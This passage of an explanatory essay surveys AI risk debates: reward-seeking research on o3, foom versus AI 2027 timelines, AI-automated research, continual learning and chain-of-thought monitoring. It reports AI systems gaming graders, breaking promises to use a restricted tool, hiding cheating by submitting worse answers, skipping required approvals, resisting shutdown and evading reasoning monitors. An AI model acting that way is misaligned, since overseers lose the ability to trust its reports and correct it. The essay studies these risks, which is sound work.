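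But it does not follow that they would harm people to do so, since sparing people may leave just as many options open. The result also depends on the random ranking. If training gave a machine a strong preference for obeying its operators, it could rank switching off first, however many other outcomes there were. According to AI Frontiers, Gallow concluded that instrumental convergence contains "grains of truth" but falls well short of making catastrophe the default. Peter Salib, who co-wrote the essay, has also questioned whether a rational AI would want to build a more powerful successor, because it could not be sure the successor would share its goals.

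### What imitation changed

An LLM picks up ordinary human aims, along with grammar and facts, by learning to predict text in which people answer questions, apologize for mistakes and stop when a job is done. Nobody writes a goal into it before training. The AI Frontiers essay argues that a system whose intelligence comes mainly from imitation will have roughly the goals of the people it imitates. It adds that LLMs became excellent reasoners without becoming maximizers of any kind, and that it is hard to imagine one endlessly recounting paperclips.

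This is good evidence against the random draw. But the essay's suggestion that LLMs seem to refute the concerns about instrumental convergence goes too far. Those concerns apply to systems that choose actions by how well they serve a goal, so a chatbot that doesn't work this way is not a counterexample. LLMs instead undermined the expectation that any very capable AI would single-mindedly pursue a goal.

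Imitation isn't entirely reassuring either, because people also lie, hoard and fight to stay alive, and a model can learn this from human text without working out for itself that survival is useful. The essay similarly notes that having human goals doesn't stop people from going to war over scarce resources. It predicts that AIs and people will compete in the same way, and proposes letting sufficiently capable AIs make contracts, hold property and bring some kinds of lawsuits, so that both sides have more to gain from cooperating. This remedy would make little sense for a paperclip maximizer that could take what it wanted.

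### The return of reinforcement learning

The picture of AI as an imitator may also fit only one period of AI development. Companies have greatly expanded reinforcement learning since 2024, and the AI Frontiers essay warned in May 2025 that this might undo some of the benefit of imitation. It compared the training of reasoning models to that of AlphaZero, which mastered board games by playing against itself and found strategies that looked strange to people.

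Reinforcement learning can produce a goal that is neither random nor intended. In one well-known experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of a video game level. The agent learned to run right, which earned the same reward until someone moved the coin. A more capable system might learn to pursue the reward itself.

Researchers call this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that spun in circles to collect points. The boat was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a reward to seek. A model that could rig a test but holds back only because it expects a grader to notice is reward-seeking without reward hacking, and its behavior looks perfect.

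Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model will do the same things as long as the grader, the automated program that scores a model's work, rewards what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026).

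Telling a model what the grader rewards did not work reliably, because models sometimes recognized the test. One treated the grader's stated preference as a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. So the researchers trained models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers that presented the preference as a fact. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes another early failure. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents about a fictional European law on coding style. It concluded that the leadership would want to follow the law, so it adopted the style.

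The solution was to set two authorities against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader rewards a feature, f, while the developer prefers the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies in how often f appears:

gap = rate of f when the grader rewards it and the developer does not want it − rate of f when the developer wants it and the grader does not reward it

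A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero. A positive gap means it follows the grader, and a negative gap means it follows the developer.

### What happened to o3

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that targeted only capabilities and included no safety training. They began with trivial coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor tended to grow as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the researchers tested conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. This makes it less likely that later versions were just more responsive to anything they had read about authority.

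Another test involved honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish its task without the tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 percent | 24 percent | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87 percent | 9 percent | 78 points |

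The late version broke its promise about 87 percent of the time even before it had read any of the documents, so that figure doesn't show that the documents taught the model to lie. The documents in which the grader rewarded honesty did change its behavior, nearly eliminating the broken promises. The late version could keep a promise, but whether it did depended largely on which behavior it expected to be rewarded.

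The researchers limit their claims to unreleased versions of one model, tested mostly on coding tasks. They also checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority, and it identified the right authority each time on short programming tasks. Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat, and that version showed a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

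For a course project, the pseudonymous researcher vigji tried to repeat the main finding on the open model Olmo 3, comparing versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning for the tendency to develop, or the effect may depend on details of OpenAI's training. Either explanation would mean that reinforcement learning does not always produce the effect.

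Other companies' models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a Claude model obtained a test's answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is reward-seeking, but a careful human cheat would do the same. Reinforcement learning can select the human habits that score well without replacing them with alien ones.

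### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Developers train models on many kinds of task so that what the models learn will carry over to new ones. Reward-seeking may carry over as well. Suppose a company runs 100,000 rounds of reinforcement learning, divided evenly among the kinds of task. If there are 10 kinds, a trick that works on only one of them gets 10,000 rounds of practice, and if there are 1,000 kinds, it gets 100. Working out what the grader checks is useful on every kind, so that habit gets all 100,000 rounds in both cases.

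*Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a mathematical toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more or less common. The team tested this framework, called trait selection decomposition, on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that more varied training, with compute held fixed, favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

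The variety of training tasks cannot fully explain reward-seeking, because doing what the developer intended also works on every kind of task. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic also carries over between tasks and is harmless. Reward-seeking has an advantage over honest effort only where the grader rewards something the developer did not want. The danger of the training therefore depends on how often graders make mistakes that a model can learn to predict.

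None of this requires an LLM, since a world model or a brain-like system that learned from an imperfect score could develop the same habit. It does require training by reward, and the resulting system differs somewhat from the machine Bostrom described. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that a reward-seeker pursues only the score for its current task, so two copies have no common goal to conspire for. Many such systems might also settle for something that is easy to provide. Redwood therefore considers them easier to defend against than systems that secretly share a long-term plan, though it expects them to pose an enormous risk of loss of control once they are far more capable than people.

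### A brain-like system and the case for mixing

Byrnes thinks the older fears would fully apply to a brain-like paradigm. In *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts a sudden jump in how hard AI is to align and how prone it is to scheme and deceive. He argues that an LLM learns to write as people do, whereas a brain-like system would read the same text to learn how the world works, then use that knowledge to get whatever its reward system favors. It could know what a kind person would do and have no inclination to do it. Byrnes attributes much of human kindness to innate social drives, which nobody yet knows how to program.

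One reply is that developers can mix any method with imitation. Today's reasoning models are already trained with such a mixture, and the builders of a brain-like agent could start by having it copy people, or reward it for acting as a person would. Byrnes explains why adding human text to the training data would not be enough, since the system also has to learn to act like the people who wrote it, but he does not show that it would be impossible for the system to learn this.

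Developers might stop training AI systems to imitate people for some kinds of work but not others. The first version of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games before it improved by playing itself. AlphaGo Zero skipped the human games and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A company that saw similar results in other fields would be tempted to drop imitation because it limited performance. But for work without a clear winner, such as advising a patient or managing a team, human examples are one of the few ways to define good performance, so companies would have commercial reasons to keep using them.

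Imitation could also wear off. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines how a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning affect the outcome. One of its themes is that the rich get richer, since a strategy that is already common gets more practice and pulls further ahead. That favors starting with a well-behaved imitator. But a good start may only buy time if the grader keeps rewarding the wrong thing. Suppose that reward-seeking begins a thousand times rarer than honest effort and that each round of training raises its relative odds by 1 percent. It catches up after n rounds, where

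1.01ⁿ = 1,000, so n ≈ 694

If the bad habit begins a million times rarer, it catches up after about 1,388 rounds, so making it a thousand times rarer has only doubled the delay. The calculation leaves out the hopeful possibility that the habit is too rare to appear during training, in which case it cannot earn any reward.

### Which fears need a particular kind of training

The threats in this debate respond differently to a change in training.

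| Threat | What it requires | If developers stopped using imitation | If they stopped using reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system resists shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its goal | A capable system that pursues goals | Remains | Remains if the system still pursues goals |
| The system has a goal that no person would have | A source of goals other than human example | More likely | Less likely |
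| The system copies human greed, rivalry or deceit | Training on human behavior | Less likely | Remains |
| The system behaves well only when it expects a grader to check | Rewards from an imperfect grader | Remains, and may get worse | Mostly disappears |

Only the first row is nearly independent of architecture, and critics can fairly object that arguments this general are hard to test. The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, so a well-behaved LLM could not refute it. People stop learning from the evidence if they count every misbehaving model as confirmation and dismiss every well-behaved one as the wrong kind of AI.

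The objection is strongest against the claim that catastrophe is the default, because nobody can estimate how likely catastrophe is without knowing how real systems acquire their goals. It is weaker against instrumental convergence, which Gallow checked by calculation and found to hold only in part. Researchers can also look for patterns that hold across many kinds of training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and observed the resulting agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that the most noticeable features of the training environments drove what the agents did in new ones. Goals learned this way can be unintended, as with the agent that ran past the coin, but they are far from random.

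Experiments like these make the general arguments more informative by tying them to particular training methods, but the results apply only as long as those methods are used. The o3 study gives precise numbers for one training run but provides little evidence about a brain-like system. Byrnes's prediction covers such a system, but nobody can test it directly until someone builds one. A developer trying to build one would have good reason to check for reward-seeking from the earliest versions, before the system was capable enough to hide it.

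## How fast AI is assumed to improve, and who could build it

Checking early versions of a new system for bad behavior works only if the system stays weak long enough for someone to study it. Two well-known scenarios differ on whether it would. In the older one, a small team with little hardware makes a sudden leap to superintelligence. In the newer one, a few companies with vast data centers reach it in steps, by handing more and more of their research to AI.

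### From a basement to a data center

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since around 2000, was the main advocate of the sudden scenario. As Byrnes summarizes it in *Foom & Doom 1*, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. The system needs very little compute and makes most of that progress by improving itself. The world is still much like today's and has not prepared. People call this "foom", or a "brain in a box in a basement".

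In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the idea with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought intelligence depended on a few deep insights, and that a system able to rewrite its own code could build on them faster than anyone outside could respond. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements by many groups that copy and trade with each other, so no single project would get far ahead. He also thought a machine would need an enormous store of knowledge, and he admired Cyc, a project whose staff had been entering common-sense knowledge by hand since the 1980s.

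LLMs did turn out to need an enormous store of knowledge, but they got it from one fairly simple learning method rather than from people typing it in. A handful of companies spending billions of dollars on training fits neither man's picture very well.

*AI 2027* describes a fictional company called OpenBrain that automates its own research. In March 2027 of the story, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an AI programmer, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed. That comes to 1.5 million person-years of programming in a year, so Byrnes reasonably reads the scenario as one in which AI progress takes millions of person-years. Yet this labor makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve only about four times as fast, partly because a shortage of chips delays experiments. By September, a better model makes them improve about 50 times as fast.

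In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a revised model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than before, mainly because the forecasters expected less help from AI before that point. In the revised model, companies still reach superintelligence by automating their research.

| Question | Sudden scenario | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the ability come from? | A few insights into how to learn and think | Larger models, more training and a great deal of AI-run research |
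| How much hardware does it take? | One computer or a few | Some of the largest data centers in the world |
| How much work remains after the first impressive results? | Very little | Millions of person-years, mostly done by AI |
| What do outsiders see beforehand? | Almost nothing | Several generations of widely used products |
| Who gets there first? | A small team | One of a few leading companies |

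The small team may reflect the technology of its time, since in 2008 a university group with ordinary computers could do leading AI research. The giant data center in *AI 2027* could also reflect the technology of its time.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* offers a formula that helps to compare the two:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Progress becomes five times as fast if effort grows tenfold while improvement becomes twice as hard, or if effort stays the same and improvement becomes a fifth as hard. Byrnes and *AI 2027* both predict rapid improvement, and he uses the formula to explain why. In *AI 2027*, AI research is hard and getting harder, but AI workers increase the effort even more. Byrnes thinks the research is hard only because researchers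 have the wrong method.

### Byrnes's case for the older scenario

Byrnes believes there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that LLMs lack. He points to the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which consists of about 100 million repeating units that he thinks all run more or less the same learning algorithm. He also points to the rather small genome that has to hold the instructions for building a brain, and to how little evolution changed between the ancestors we share with chimpanzees and us. People with this same brain design later invented farming, computers and rockets, though none of these had helped their ancestors survive on the savannah.

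Three estimates follow from this, all of them guesses:

- **Compute:** training a human-level system would take about a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4.
- **Work:** getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years. Fifteen researchers could do 30 person-years of work in two years.
- **Time:** the same stretch would last between zero and two years. A single training run might cover all of it.

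Byrnes's compute estimate is roughly consistent with his other figures, though it could still be wrong. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at full speed, so ten of them would need a little over three weeks. Byrnes mentions a single gaming GPU, but says in a footnote that he actually expects researchers to use "ten H100s or whatever" and finish in a couple of weeks. The estimate of about 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime of learning is fifty times higher than his.

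Byrnes's estimate of the work needed starts from the point when the new method does something visibly impressive that LLMs cannot do. He does not think inventing the method will be easy, and he puts it "probably 5 to 25 years" away. He argues that an LLM becomes useful quickly by imitating human writing, then has trouble going far beyond it. A brain-like system would have to work everything out from scratch, so by the time it could use language and do useful intellectual work, it would already have solved nearly every problem on the way to superintelligence. Byrnes differs from Yudkowsky mainly in thinking that this does not require self-improvement, because most of the leap to superintelligence would be over before the system could do excellent AI research.

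One objection is that somebody would already have found such a method, given the money at stake. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with huge profit potential. His exceptions include Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases, which people could have invented many years earlier. These examples show that people can overlook a valuable invention for years, but far more researchers have looked for better learning algorithms than for ways to improve luggage.

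Commenters on the post raise two more objections. Several architectures, including Mamba, match the transformer but do not clearly beat it, which one commenter takes as a sign that researchers have already found the simple core and that most of the remaining gains come from scale. Another argues that arithmetic is the wrong measure, because the brain's strength lies in communication across its connections, which GPUs handle poorly. He estimates that matching one brain would take about 5,000 GPUs. If that is even roughly right, the work would require a fair-sized data center rather than a basement, but the figure came from a chatbot and he had not checked it.

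### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied to Byrnes in the comments. His argument does not depend on LLMs reaching superintelligence, and he says he would expect much the same pace of AI progress without them. His reply helps test Byrnes's complaint about the field, because he sounds as if he expects LLMs to last but has reasons that would apply to another method.

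Greenblatt first argues that a weaker version of the new method will come before the finished one. He thinks that to match top experts, early versions might need a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning. At 10^24 FLOP per lifetime, that is 10^27 FLOP, above every legal threshold now in force. He therefore expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone with a much larger cluster will train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

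He also expects developers to combine the new method with LLMs, which would make it part of existing trends. He doubts that they could perfect the method quickly, even if its core is simple. The main ideas behind modern LLMs would fit into a 30-page guide, he says, but getting from those ideas to current models took many years of research.

Byrnes had compared brain-like AI to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to become far better than any human. Greenblatt puts numbers on that last stretch. He measures skill in standard deviations among Go players, and estimates that AlphaZero gained between two and four for each tenfold increase in compute. He places a skilled player two standard deviations above the median, and a strongly superhuman program at 7.5, which is three above the best human. The gap is 5.5, so:

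increase in compute = 10^(5.5 ÷ gain per tenfold increase)

A gain of four standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute gives a factor of about 24, and a gain of two gives about 560. Greenblatt's range is 30 to 300. He expects future AI to gain more slowly around the level of the top humans, at about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the last three standard deviations alone would take about 300 times more compute.

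The evidence for these figures is rough. Between hours 15 and 40 of its training, one version of AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best, which suggests a gain near the top of the range. Greenblatt warns that comparing two moments in one run can make progress look faster than it was. Go is also a single game with a clear winner, so the result may not apply to other tasks.

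The Go estimate is a weaker objection to Byrnes's argument than Greenblatt's claim about inefficient early versions. If a new method matched a skilled human on ten H100s, 30 to 300 times as much compute would be 300 to 3,000 H100s for the same few weeks, which many companies could rent. If Greenblatt is right, the first impressive systems would belong to people with tens of thousands of chips.

### Byrnes's answer

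Byrnes accepts that a brain-like system will work badly before it works well. But he thinks the early versions will do nothing that LLMs cannot already do, so they will attract little attention, and the system will be almost finished by the time it impresses anyone.

He doubts that adding imitation would help. If Alice hears Bob say something she does not understand, she will probably ask what he means. If a device in her brain made her repeat Bob's words whenever the same situation came up, she would sound more knowledgeable but learn less. Greenblatt replies that LLMs do not use their training data this way, since training on miscellaneous code makes them better at quite different tasks.

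Byrnes compares LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which played about as well as decent human players, and compares the new method he expects to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that this analogy counts against the basement scenario, because it implies that LLMs will first automate a substantial share of human work and that a company will then use vast computing resources to surpass the best humans over a year or two.

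Another commenter argues that evolution can keep a change only if it is useful by itself, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many separately useful parts, perhaps 20. Researchers who had found only some of them would then have a partly capable machine. The best reply in the thread is that engineers developed the steam engine through a long series of cruder engines that all worked, but someone copying a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Brain-like AI could therefore arrive more suddenly if researchers copy the brain than if they reinvent it.

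Byrnes can't think of anything other than missing insights that could slow progress. Greenblatt's answer, that it takes time to make an algorithm a thousand times more efficient, fits the history of LLMs better. In February 2026 Byrnes published a longer analysis of that history, arguing that the long series of efficiency gains comes from features of LLMs that brain-like AI would not share, such as their reliance on huge amounts of data. Existing systems can't be used to test which of them is right. The record of other technologies supports Greenblatt's view but does not rule out Byrnes's, and even a small chance of having almost no warning is enough to matter.

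### How much AI research AI already does

*AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research, and by late 2026 there was some evidence that it does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI. Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Its model Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated the task was, from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

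The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but none of the measured work was fully autonomous. The company's own model rated the work, and the share of tasks Claude led doesn't measure its share of the progress.

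METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying how fast its models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. METR concluded that the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled since the period from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the increase, which would mean that the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one. Faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR also found that AI by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

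A doubling is within the range *AI 2027* gives for this period, from a 50 percent boost in early 2026 to a fourfold one in March 2027. The comparison is rough, because the scenario's figures measure better algorithms and METR relied mainly on benchmark scores. When METR included models from every developer, the speedup was only 1.4 times. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot determine the speedup for themselves.

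Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI is speeding up its research. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, though AI was automating parts of it. On November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI helping to improve itself had been a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Both could be true if AI removed some delays but not others, or if things changed in the meantime. Executives describing a run of successful products also use looser standards than people writing a safety assessment.

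### Whether this help would reach a new method

These figures are for AI helping to improve LLMs, a task with well-tested code, familiar benchmarks and thousands of earlier experiments to learn from. Some of that help would carry over to work on a brain-like system or a world model. Any new method requires writing code, fixing bugs and running experiments, and an AI agent can do these things without understanding the overall direction of the research.

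Choosing the direction is harder. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude had to pick the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But these sessions took place at a company that builds LLMs, whereas a researcher with a new method has few past results to consult. Early versions of the method may also score so badly on the usual benchmarks that an agent told to raise the score would abandon them.

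Byrnes expects LLMs to help find the new method only in the way that search engines and programming tools do. That prediction looks weaker than it did in 2025, because LLMs have since helped to solve long-open mathematical problems, and a tool that can do this might well find a better learning algorithm. But a computer can check a proof line by line, whereas testing a learning algorithm requires building and training it. If Byrnes is right about compute, those tests would need little of it, which would make the search easier to automate.

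LLMs could also delay the discovery if, as Alexander expects, leading companies do not look for other methods while LLMs keep improving. As LLMs improve, a new method has to do more before anyone notices it. According to Byrnes, this shortens the warning, because the method would be closer to superintelligence by the time it did something LLMs could not.

Who makes the discovery may matter more than when it is made. If the discovery takes a great deal of AI labor, the companies with the best internal models and the most chips to run them are the most likely to make it. The new method would then start at companies that governments already watch, even if it could later run in a basement. Byrnes considers this possibility only briefly, saying that even if LLMs do find the method, he is more concerned with what happens afterward.

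### Warning time, actors and regulation

| | Sudden leap | Steady climb with LLMs | New method that starts on large clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning after the first impressive results | Two years at most, perhaps none | Several years, with the fastest changes at the end | Probably more than a year |
| Who could build it | Tens of thousands of actors once the method is known | A few companies | A few companies at first, then many others |
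| Effect of regulating today's leading companies | Small, unless one of them finds the method | Large | Large at first, if they are the ones to adopt it |

Even in the middle column, warning depends on someone outside the companies being able to see what is happening. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, cautions that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out, and that nearly all the evidence comes from what companies choose to release. Benchmarks are a poor substitute because, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), they may not reflect how much research AI has automated. It can also be unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models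 posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

Measures of this kind are worth having if steady improvement is at all likely, and the 2026 evidence suggests that it is. They would reveal little about a sudden leap. For example, a survey of how much work Claude does at Anthropic would not detect a better idea developed by fifteen people elsewhere.

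The discovery would also change the number of actors. Before it, a government would have to follow the research groups trying to replace LLMs. Some, such as LeCun's AMI Labs, are easy to find. Others are academics who test small models and publish the results, and Byrnes thinks a government is so unlikely to regulate them that discussing it is a waste of time. After the discovery, the number of possible builders jumps to tens of thousands unless the discoverers keep the method secret. Byrnes sees secrecy as the only route to a deliberate slowdown. One group would need to be far ahead and willing to use its lead for safety tests, and he expects the slowdown to last months, not years.

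Byrnes also warns that campaigns against LLMs may help researchers who are working on a replacement. These researchers can say that they dislike LLMs too, and they often describe their own systems as more controllable or more robust. He thinks most of them are sincere. A law that burdened only LLM developers could push money and talent toward their work, which is the work he fears most.

Rules based on ability or research spending would avoid that bias, but they would not cover a small team until its first impressive result. If progress is steady, officials can wait for evidence and tighten the rules as it arrives. In Byrnes's scenario, they would have to act while the method still looked like an academic curiosity, with no good way to distinguish it from the many that will fail.

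## The assumption that a model is fixed at release and reasons in readable text

Officials who find the right company in time still have to judge what it has built. They currently rely mostly on tests that the developer runs before release. Once people are using the model, the developer can also read the reasoning it writes as it works. Test results stay accurate only if the model doesn't change afterward, and reading its reasoning helps only if it does its important thinking in words. Most LLMs still meet both conditions, but less fully than they did in 2025.

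### One evaluation for every copy

Leading companies usually test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network, before they release it. If the results are worrying, the company may guard the model's weights more closely or train the model to refuse such requests. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call this model-level governance. They find it in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and in EU, California and New York laws that focus on how companies develop and release models.

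Companies have a lot of freedom in how they test. Jackson and colleagues note that the EU AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 and the commitments that 16 AI developers signed at a summit in Seoul all recommend risk assessments but leave most of the method undefined. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods, but experts disagree on what those are.

Testing before release is efficient as long as the weights stay fixed, because a developer can spend weeks examining one set of weights and apply the results to every copy. But those results reveal little about a model that is substantially changed after release. For a similar reason, Jackson and colleagues want risk models to cover the whole system, including its tools and interfaces, instead of the model alone.

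### Abilities that a model gains after training

Goemans and colleagues use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from pretraining or the usual post-training. They describe three kinds that already matter (inference, systems and assets) and three that may matter later.

| Source of the gain | What changes | Why a test before release can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | The model uses more computation per answer | A determined user may spend more on one task than testers did |
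| Systems | Someone adds tools, detailed instructions or other agents | Outsiders keep inventing new combinations |
| Assets | Someone adds restricted data, expertise or equipment | Testers do not have the asset |
| Embodiment | The model controls a robot | A mistake that was harmless in text can injure someone |
| Continual learning | The weights change during use | People are no longer using the model that testers examined |
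| Diffusion | Many copies interact with each other and with society | A test of one copy does not show how thousands behave together |

Some of these gains are large. A model with only 4 billion weights performed about as well as o3-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, by using extra inference in a new way. Google's Big Sleep, which combined an LLM with tools such as a code browser and a debugger, was the first LLM agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Goemans and colleagues also cite research suggesting that specialized data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would.

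They argue that few organizations can afford to pretrain a leading model, but many people can afford to experiment with one. Once somebody finds a good way to combine a model with tools, others can copy it for free. Better models also make more of these combinations work. The developer therefore has more and more possibilities to anticipate before release.

One objection is that the underlying model still limits what any of this can achieve. Big Sleep and other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept that testing models will remain useful. But they reply that as widely available models improve, more people will be able to reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the most capable systems still depend on the best models. This reply is convincing for misuse that requires only a good enough system.

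Goemans and colleagues propose that testers ask what someone with a given budget could get a model to do in a given time, instead of looking for the model's absolute limit. Developers would also retest released models whenever outsiders found a new technique. Other proposals would add duties for companies that build much more capable systems on top of someone else's model, give AI agents traceable identities, and have cloud providers watch for signs of misuse. The researchers concede that cloud monitoring may be illegal or too expensive. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and some of these proposals would shift responsibility from model developers to other companies. But Google is also a major cloud provider, so it would take on some of that responsibility itself.

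### A system that passes its tests and then changes

Continual learning is the most direct challenge to testing before release, because it changes the model itself. Goemans and colleagues warn that a safe model could become unsafe if a malicious user feeds it bad data or if it accidentally unlearns its safety training. Ordinary use could also make a model unsafe.

Suppose a company tests an office agent that deletes old files and must ask a manager before each deletion. Testers give it 1,000 deletions to make, and it asks every time. If it really skipped the question 0.3 percent of the time, the chance of such a clean result would be

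0.997^1,000 ≈ 5 percent

The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.3 percent.

After release, the agent keeps adjusting its weights to get better ratings from the people it works for. The managers at one office approve every request and give higher ratings when the work is done quickly. Asking for approval takes time and never changes the outcome, so the agent's habit of asking weakens. Three months later, it deletes files without asking 5 percent of the time. If the office deletes 200 files a month, that means about ten deletions without approval, when the test results implied fewer than one. The testers were right about the model they examined, but its behavior changed after release without anyone attacking it.

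At a stricter office, another copy might keep asking. If 500 offices each had a copy that updated itself every week, there would be 26,000 versions in a year, far too many for the developer to examine as carefully as the original. The developer could instead combine what all the copies learned into one weekly update. That would leave 52 versions to test, but a bad habit from one office could spread to the other 499.

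An agent with fixed weights can still change, though less drastically, by keeping notes. It might write that managers always approve deletions from a certain folder, and then stop asking for approval. A person can read that note and delete it, but a single lesson stored in a model's weights is harder to find and remove. Restoring an older version of the model would also erase the useful things the agent had learned since.

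Goemans and colleagues suggest monitoring models after release, which the EU's code of practice already requires to some extent, but they say much depends on how developers implement continual learning. A company that tested every update before using it would in effect be releasing fixed models frequently. The existing rules could work better for those releases than for an agent that learned from every conversation.

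### Why current models write down their reasoning

When a developer can rely less on tests before release, it has a greater need to notice problems during use. That depends on the system's monitorability, which is how well an overseer can tell what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs.

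Models write out their reasoning partly because their architecture requires it. A transformer processes each token through a stack of layers, and information moves only upward. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model outputs it as a token and then reads that token. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down intermediate results while doing a hard math problem.

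A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose a problem takes 1,200 steps that must happen in order, and each layer can do one step. The number of passes through the stack must be at least

steps in the problem ÷ layers in the stack

A model with 100 layers needs at least 12 passes and has to write down its results between them. If it had 200 layers, or used the same 100 twice in each pass, it would need only six. Real models write much more than this minimum. The calculation also explains why OpenAI offered its comparison of GPT-6 Astra's depth with GPT-4's as reassurance, since a model that can do only twice as much in one pass still has to write down a lot.

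*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by 41 researchers from competing AI companies and other organizations, bases a case for monitoring on this limit. The researchers expect the most serious harms, such as a model secretly copying itself to other computers, to require long planning, some of which would then have to pass through the chain of thought. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only from habit, which is weaker protection because the habit could change.

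A model could in principle use words as a private code, but Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly use words as people do because they learned from human text. Models planning to cheat have written things as plain as "Let's hack." Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might write down only the innocent part of its reasoning, and that some dangerous actions may take little reasoning at all.

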